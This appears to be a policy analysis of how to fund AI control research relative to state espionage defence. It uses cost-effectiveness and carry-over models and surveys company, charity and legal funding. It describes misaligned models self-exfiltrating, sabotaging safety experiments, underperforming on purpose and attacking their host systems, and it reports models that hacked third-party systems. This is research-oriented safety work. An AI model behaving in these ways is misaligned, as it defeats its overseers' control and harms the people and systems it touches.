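The score rewards projects that are important, easy and not yet crowded:

Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

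The added 1 stands for the new project. Gekker and colleagues assume that all projects in an area, old and new, contribute equally to its value. For example, a project with an importance of 30 and an effort of 10 scores 3 if nobody else is working on it, 1.5 if one other group is, and 0.6 if four are.

The formula counts efforts rather than money, so a national programme and a small team each count as one if both could make substantial progress. It also leaves out confidential work, which could distort the comparison in either direction, because intelligence agencies conceal much of what they do about espionage and AI companies conceal much of what they do about their own models.

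The researchers counted an effort only if it was "specifically directed at the priority area". If a company paid to limit outbound data as a defense against spies, that would not count as an existing effort against self-exfiltration. The score therefore leaves out any protection that carries over from security against espionage, which makes some control projects look more neglected than they are.

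The two control projects with high importance scores had low cost-effectiveness scores. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives about 1,500 for the rules on interaction and about 45 for threat modelling, although rounding makes the first figure very approximate. The tables do not separate difficulty from crowding, but according to the paper, existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. The two projects therefore probably scored low mostly because the raters thought they would be hard.

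Those ratings may soon be out of date. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to greatly reduce the effort needed for formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. Provable limits on models depend on formal verification, so their rating would rise if it took less effort.

Threat modelling did well because it takes less effort relative to its importance. The first project would be a catalogue of the ways an agent could attack its host, including attacks that people could not carry out. An agent can run thousands of probes at once and coordinate with copies of itself, but it cannot plug in a storage drive or follow an employee through a secure door. The catalogue would also show which defences against human spies also stop a model, which would help researchers measure carry-over.

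The high score is harder to interpret because the workshop described models that attack "at the direction of an attacker", so participants may have been thinking of hijacked agents. Nobody asked the raters to score models that attack on their own, though most of the work may also help against them.

### A model of the next unit of money

A simple calculation shows how much carry-over matters. All its figures are invented.

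Suppose that protection grows with the logarithm of funding, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of value. Protection against espionage matters three times as much as control and receives 100 units of money, while control receives 5. A share *s* of the money for espionage defence also restrains misaligned models. Control then has effective funding of 5 + 100*s*, and the total value is:

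V = 3 × ln(100) + ln(5 + 100*s*)

One more unit for control adds about 1/(5 + 100*s*). One more unit for espionage defence adds 3/100 for its main purpose and *s*/(5 + 100*s*) for its side benefit. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the value of a control unit relative to an espionage unit:

R = 1 ÷ (0.15 + 4*s*)

If R is above 1, the next unit should go to control.

| Carry-over | Espionage matters as much as control | Three times as much | Ten times as much |
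|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

In the middle column, the next unit does almost seven times as much good in control as in the other use if there is no carry-over, but less than half as much if the carry-over is 0.5. The two uses do equal good when *s* is about 0.21.

Cutting direct funding for control barely changes the break-even point, which would rise only to 0.25 even if control received almost nothing. If the carry-over is above that level, the next unit of funding is better spent on espionage defence, however little anyone spends on control directly, because the side benefits have already filled much of the gap. Under these assumptions, the carry-over matters more than the small size of the control budget, which people who make the claim tend to stress.

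#### When the average misleads

Carry-over can differ between past and future spending, because much of what the state would add restrains a model less than the measures companies can take by themselves. If a fifth of past spending restrained models but none of the next unit would, R is 1.33, compared with 1.05 if a fifth of the next unit would too. The change favours control, but only modestly, because past spending already restrains models to some extent.

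Treating control as a single thing is a more serious mistake. Suppose that half its value comes from preventing self-exfiltration and half from preventing sabotage, with 2.5 units of funding for each. Suppose also that half of the spending on espionage defence helps prevent self-exfiltration, but none of it helps prevent sabotage. The average carry-over is then 0.25, and the simple formula gives R = 0.87, which favours espionage defence.

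The separate sums lead to a different recommendation:

- A unit for work on sabotage adds 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.20.
- A unit for espionage defence adds about 0.035, including its side benefit.
- A unit for work on self-exfiltration adds 0.5 ÷ 52.5, or about 0.01.

Compared with espionage defence, work on sabotage is now worth nearly six times as much, and work on self-exfiltration about a quarter as much. A funder who relied on the average would have missed sabotage work, the best option. The figures here for how much defences against theft carry over to each threat are invented, and they are more extreme than the real ones. But these defences do restrain self-exfiltration far more than they restrain sabotage.

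The logarithm probably exaggerates the value of adding money to very small budgets. A field with few trained researchers may be unable to use a sudden increase in funding, and a method helps nobody until a company adopts it. But these problems would have to reduce the value of sabotage research by more than four-fifths to change the ranking in this example.

### Who else might pay

The model's 5 units include money from any source, so a gap in state funding leaves a gap in the total only if nobody else fills it.

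#### Companies

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it had to tell investors how they might lose money. The risks in the filing include theft by foreign states, models that gain access to other people's systems, and lawsuits over harm the models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the filing also discloses that four of the company's models had hacked into third-party systems and that one had read an individual's private information. Anthropic warned that such actions could damage its brand and financial results.

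Companies list many unlikely dangers in these filings, partly because investors can sue over an omission. Still, the filing shows that a company expects to bear some of the cost when its agents misbehave, which gives it a reason to buy protection.

The filing also warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation (Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). This shared risk gives companies a reason to help each other with safety, but it also weakens each company's incentive to protect itself, because competitors would share the harm to reputation from its mistakes.

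Anthropic could afford far more control research than any government now funds openly. The commentator Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. At that rate, it takes in the $40 million published total for DARPA's AI Forge about every five hours. Zvi also thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. No company is known to publish what it spends on control alone, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the funding gap this money already fills.

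Some precautions slow a company's work. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises the rule because Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The exemption also lets a new model work on alignment and security from its first day, and sabotage in those areas could do especially lasting harm.

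According to the same post, the share filing included a warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies may therefore readily fund control measures that prevent embarrassing accidents without slowing research much, but neglect those that slow research to prevent rare disasters.

Company funding also raises a problem of independence. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk from AI, compares the technology industry's role in safety research to that of tobacco companies when they sponsored most research on smoking. A company that tests its own monitors has a reason to choose tests that the monitors will pass. Outside funding for testing monitors would therefore be useful even if companies spent enough in total.

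#### Charities

In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research into understanding and controlling AI. According to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it offered grants for anything from access to models to founding new organisations, and had "substantially more" available for good proposals.

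That one call was as large as AI Forge's published total and four times CAISSI's annual budget. Only part of the money was for control, and giving may have changed since. A foundation can also fund non-profits that are ineligible to lead AI Forge projects, and it does not have to tie the work to military uses.

Charitable money could quickly change the model's results. Suppose charities and companies raised direct funding for control from 5 units to 20. With no carry-over, the next unit for control would then be worth 1.7 times as much as a unit for espionage defence, down from 6.7 times. The break-even carry-over would fall to 0.10. Someone choosing a research topic should therefore look at total funding, since a topic that governments ignore may already be well funded by foundations.

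#### Companies that the law obliges to pay

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) expressly covers a model's own actions. It counts a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a source of catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

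The law also requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". A court might doubt that a model is a party, just as the word "person" in the federal insider-threat rules seems to exclude models. The gap matters less in this law than in the federal rules because another clause covers models that get around oversight during internal use.

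A developer has to comply with its own published framework, but it also writes that framework. Anthropic's compliance framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", according to Nathan Calvin's criticism in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If he is right, the state would have little to enforce on internal deployments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Publicity, the law's protection for whistleblowers and its ban on misleading statements are more likely than the penalty to make companies spend money.

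The law may also not cover many powerful models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. The duties on internal use would not apply to those models. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules with a threshold of 10^25.

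Federal law could also override the state's. A leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have displaced significant parts of state law, according to Zvi. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said he opposes broad pre-emption (Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names self-exfiltration and sabotage by models as threats. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign it must tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. That would show regulators where sabotage could do the most harm.

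The code's detailed measures are less even. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists four that concern insiders:

- background checks on people who might reach unreleased weights
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration
- checks for tampering in training data

Only the sandboxes are designed for a model. Checks on training data might catch a model that corrupts its successor, but none of the four measures would detect one that quietly spoils a safety experiment. A company could adopt all four and still have little protection against sabotage, even though the code lists sabotage as a threat. Legal duties therefore seem likely to raise spending first on access limits and sandboxes, areas where defence against theft already helps.

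### Fund what states will not, or steer what they fund

Control researchers and their funders could respond to this pattern by working on whatever state security programmes leave out, or by trying to change those programmes to restrain models as well as spies.

#### Working where the state does not

Sabotage is the best argument for the first strategy. A model can do its work badly without breaking any security rule, so no amount of money for espionage defence can close the gap, however carefully it is directed.

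The methods are also immature. AISI found that a company's choice of test attack can make a weak monitor look good, so companies cannot simply buy what they need. Researchers still have to work out how to detect rare, deliberate errors in code and experiments, how to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability, and how to test a monitor against a model that waits for its best opportunity. Gekker and colleagues warn against relying mainly on agents to review other agents, because models trained on similar data may fail in the same way. Independent checks on research are also neglected.

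The strategy is less convincing where companies know what to do but haven't done it. Another paper on basic monitoring would not have made OpenAI apply its product safeguards to the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Researchers who follow the first strategy may also choose a topic because governments ignore it, then find that companies already fund it.

#### Changing what the state builds

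The second strategy can achieve a lot with little money. In the model, a unit spent directly on control adds one unit of effective funding. Spending that unit on persuading the designers of security programmes adds the same amount if it raises carry-over by one percentage point, because one per cent of 100 is one. If it raises carry-over by more than that, steering is the better investment. A rise of five points would add as much as the entire direct budget for control.

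Such changes need not be expensive. A security team might only have to add monitoring to its specification for confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues also suggest mathematically verified networks that cap how much any process can upload.

The evidence regulators need about misbehaving models can also overlap with what they need about human insiders. Delaney and colleagues divide this evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The evidence about motive differs almost completely, since a company vets an employee but sets traps for a model. The evidence about opportunity is much more alike and in both cases includes who or what has access and how well the company monitors its use. A requirement covering both could extend existing work on permissions and logs to models.

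RAND's task force of AI companies, government experts and academics is working on specifications for SL5. Control researchers have reason to contribute now, because a written specification is far easier to influence than a finished data centre.

However, outsiders may have no influence over a classified programme, and a counterintelligence agency may resist adding a second purpose. Even a successful effort could give false comfort if officials described a site as safe against misaligned models when it only prevented them from escaping. The strategy also achieves nothing if the state never funds the programme.

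#### Matching the strategy to the work

| Kind of control work | Better strategy | Likely payers |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sabotage | Fund it directly | Charities, AISI, and companies where the damage is visible |
| Supervising internal use | Steer the infrastructure, fund the monitors directly | Companies, with pressure from the law |
| Limiting access | Steer security programmes | Companies and governments, mostly as part of protection against theft |

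Of the protections against espionage, limits on access carry over best to misaligned models, and funders are most willing to pay for them. A control researcher can usually contribute more by checking that a security team's limits cover software accounts and agents than by designing a separate system. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions for one task, instead of its user's full privileges. A company could build this into the account system it already uses to guard against human insiders.

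Supervising internal use requires both strategies. Security engineers can ensure that a model runs only on machines that record its actions, and the state might pay for some of this work as protection against theft. But someone still has to recognise misconduct in the records, and reviewers soon run short of attention when agents make thousands of requests. Research on which actions to show reviewers, and in what form, would therefore remain valuable even at a perfectly secured site.

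Sabotage detection is the strongest candidate for money that isn't already committed to security. This is more because espionage defence does little to help detect sabotage than because any government is indifferent to the problem, so it would still be true if states spent much more on espionage defence. The case would be weaker if AI Forge or AISI greatly expanded their work on sabotage, or if companies published evidence that their own monitors catch it reliably.
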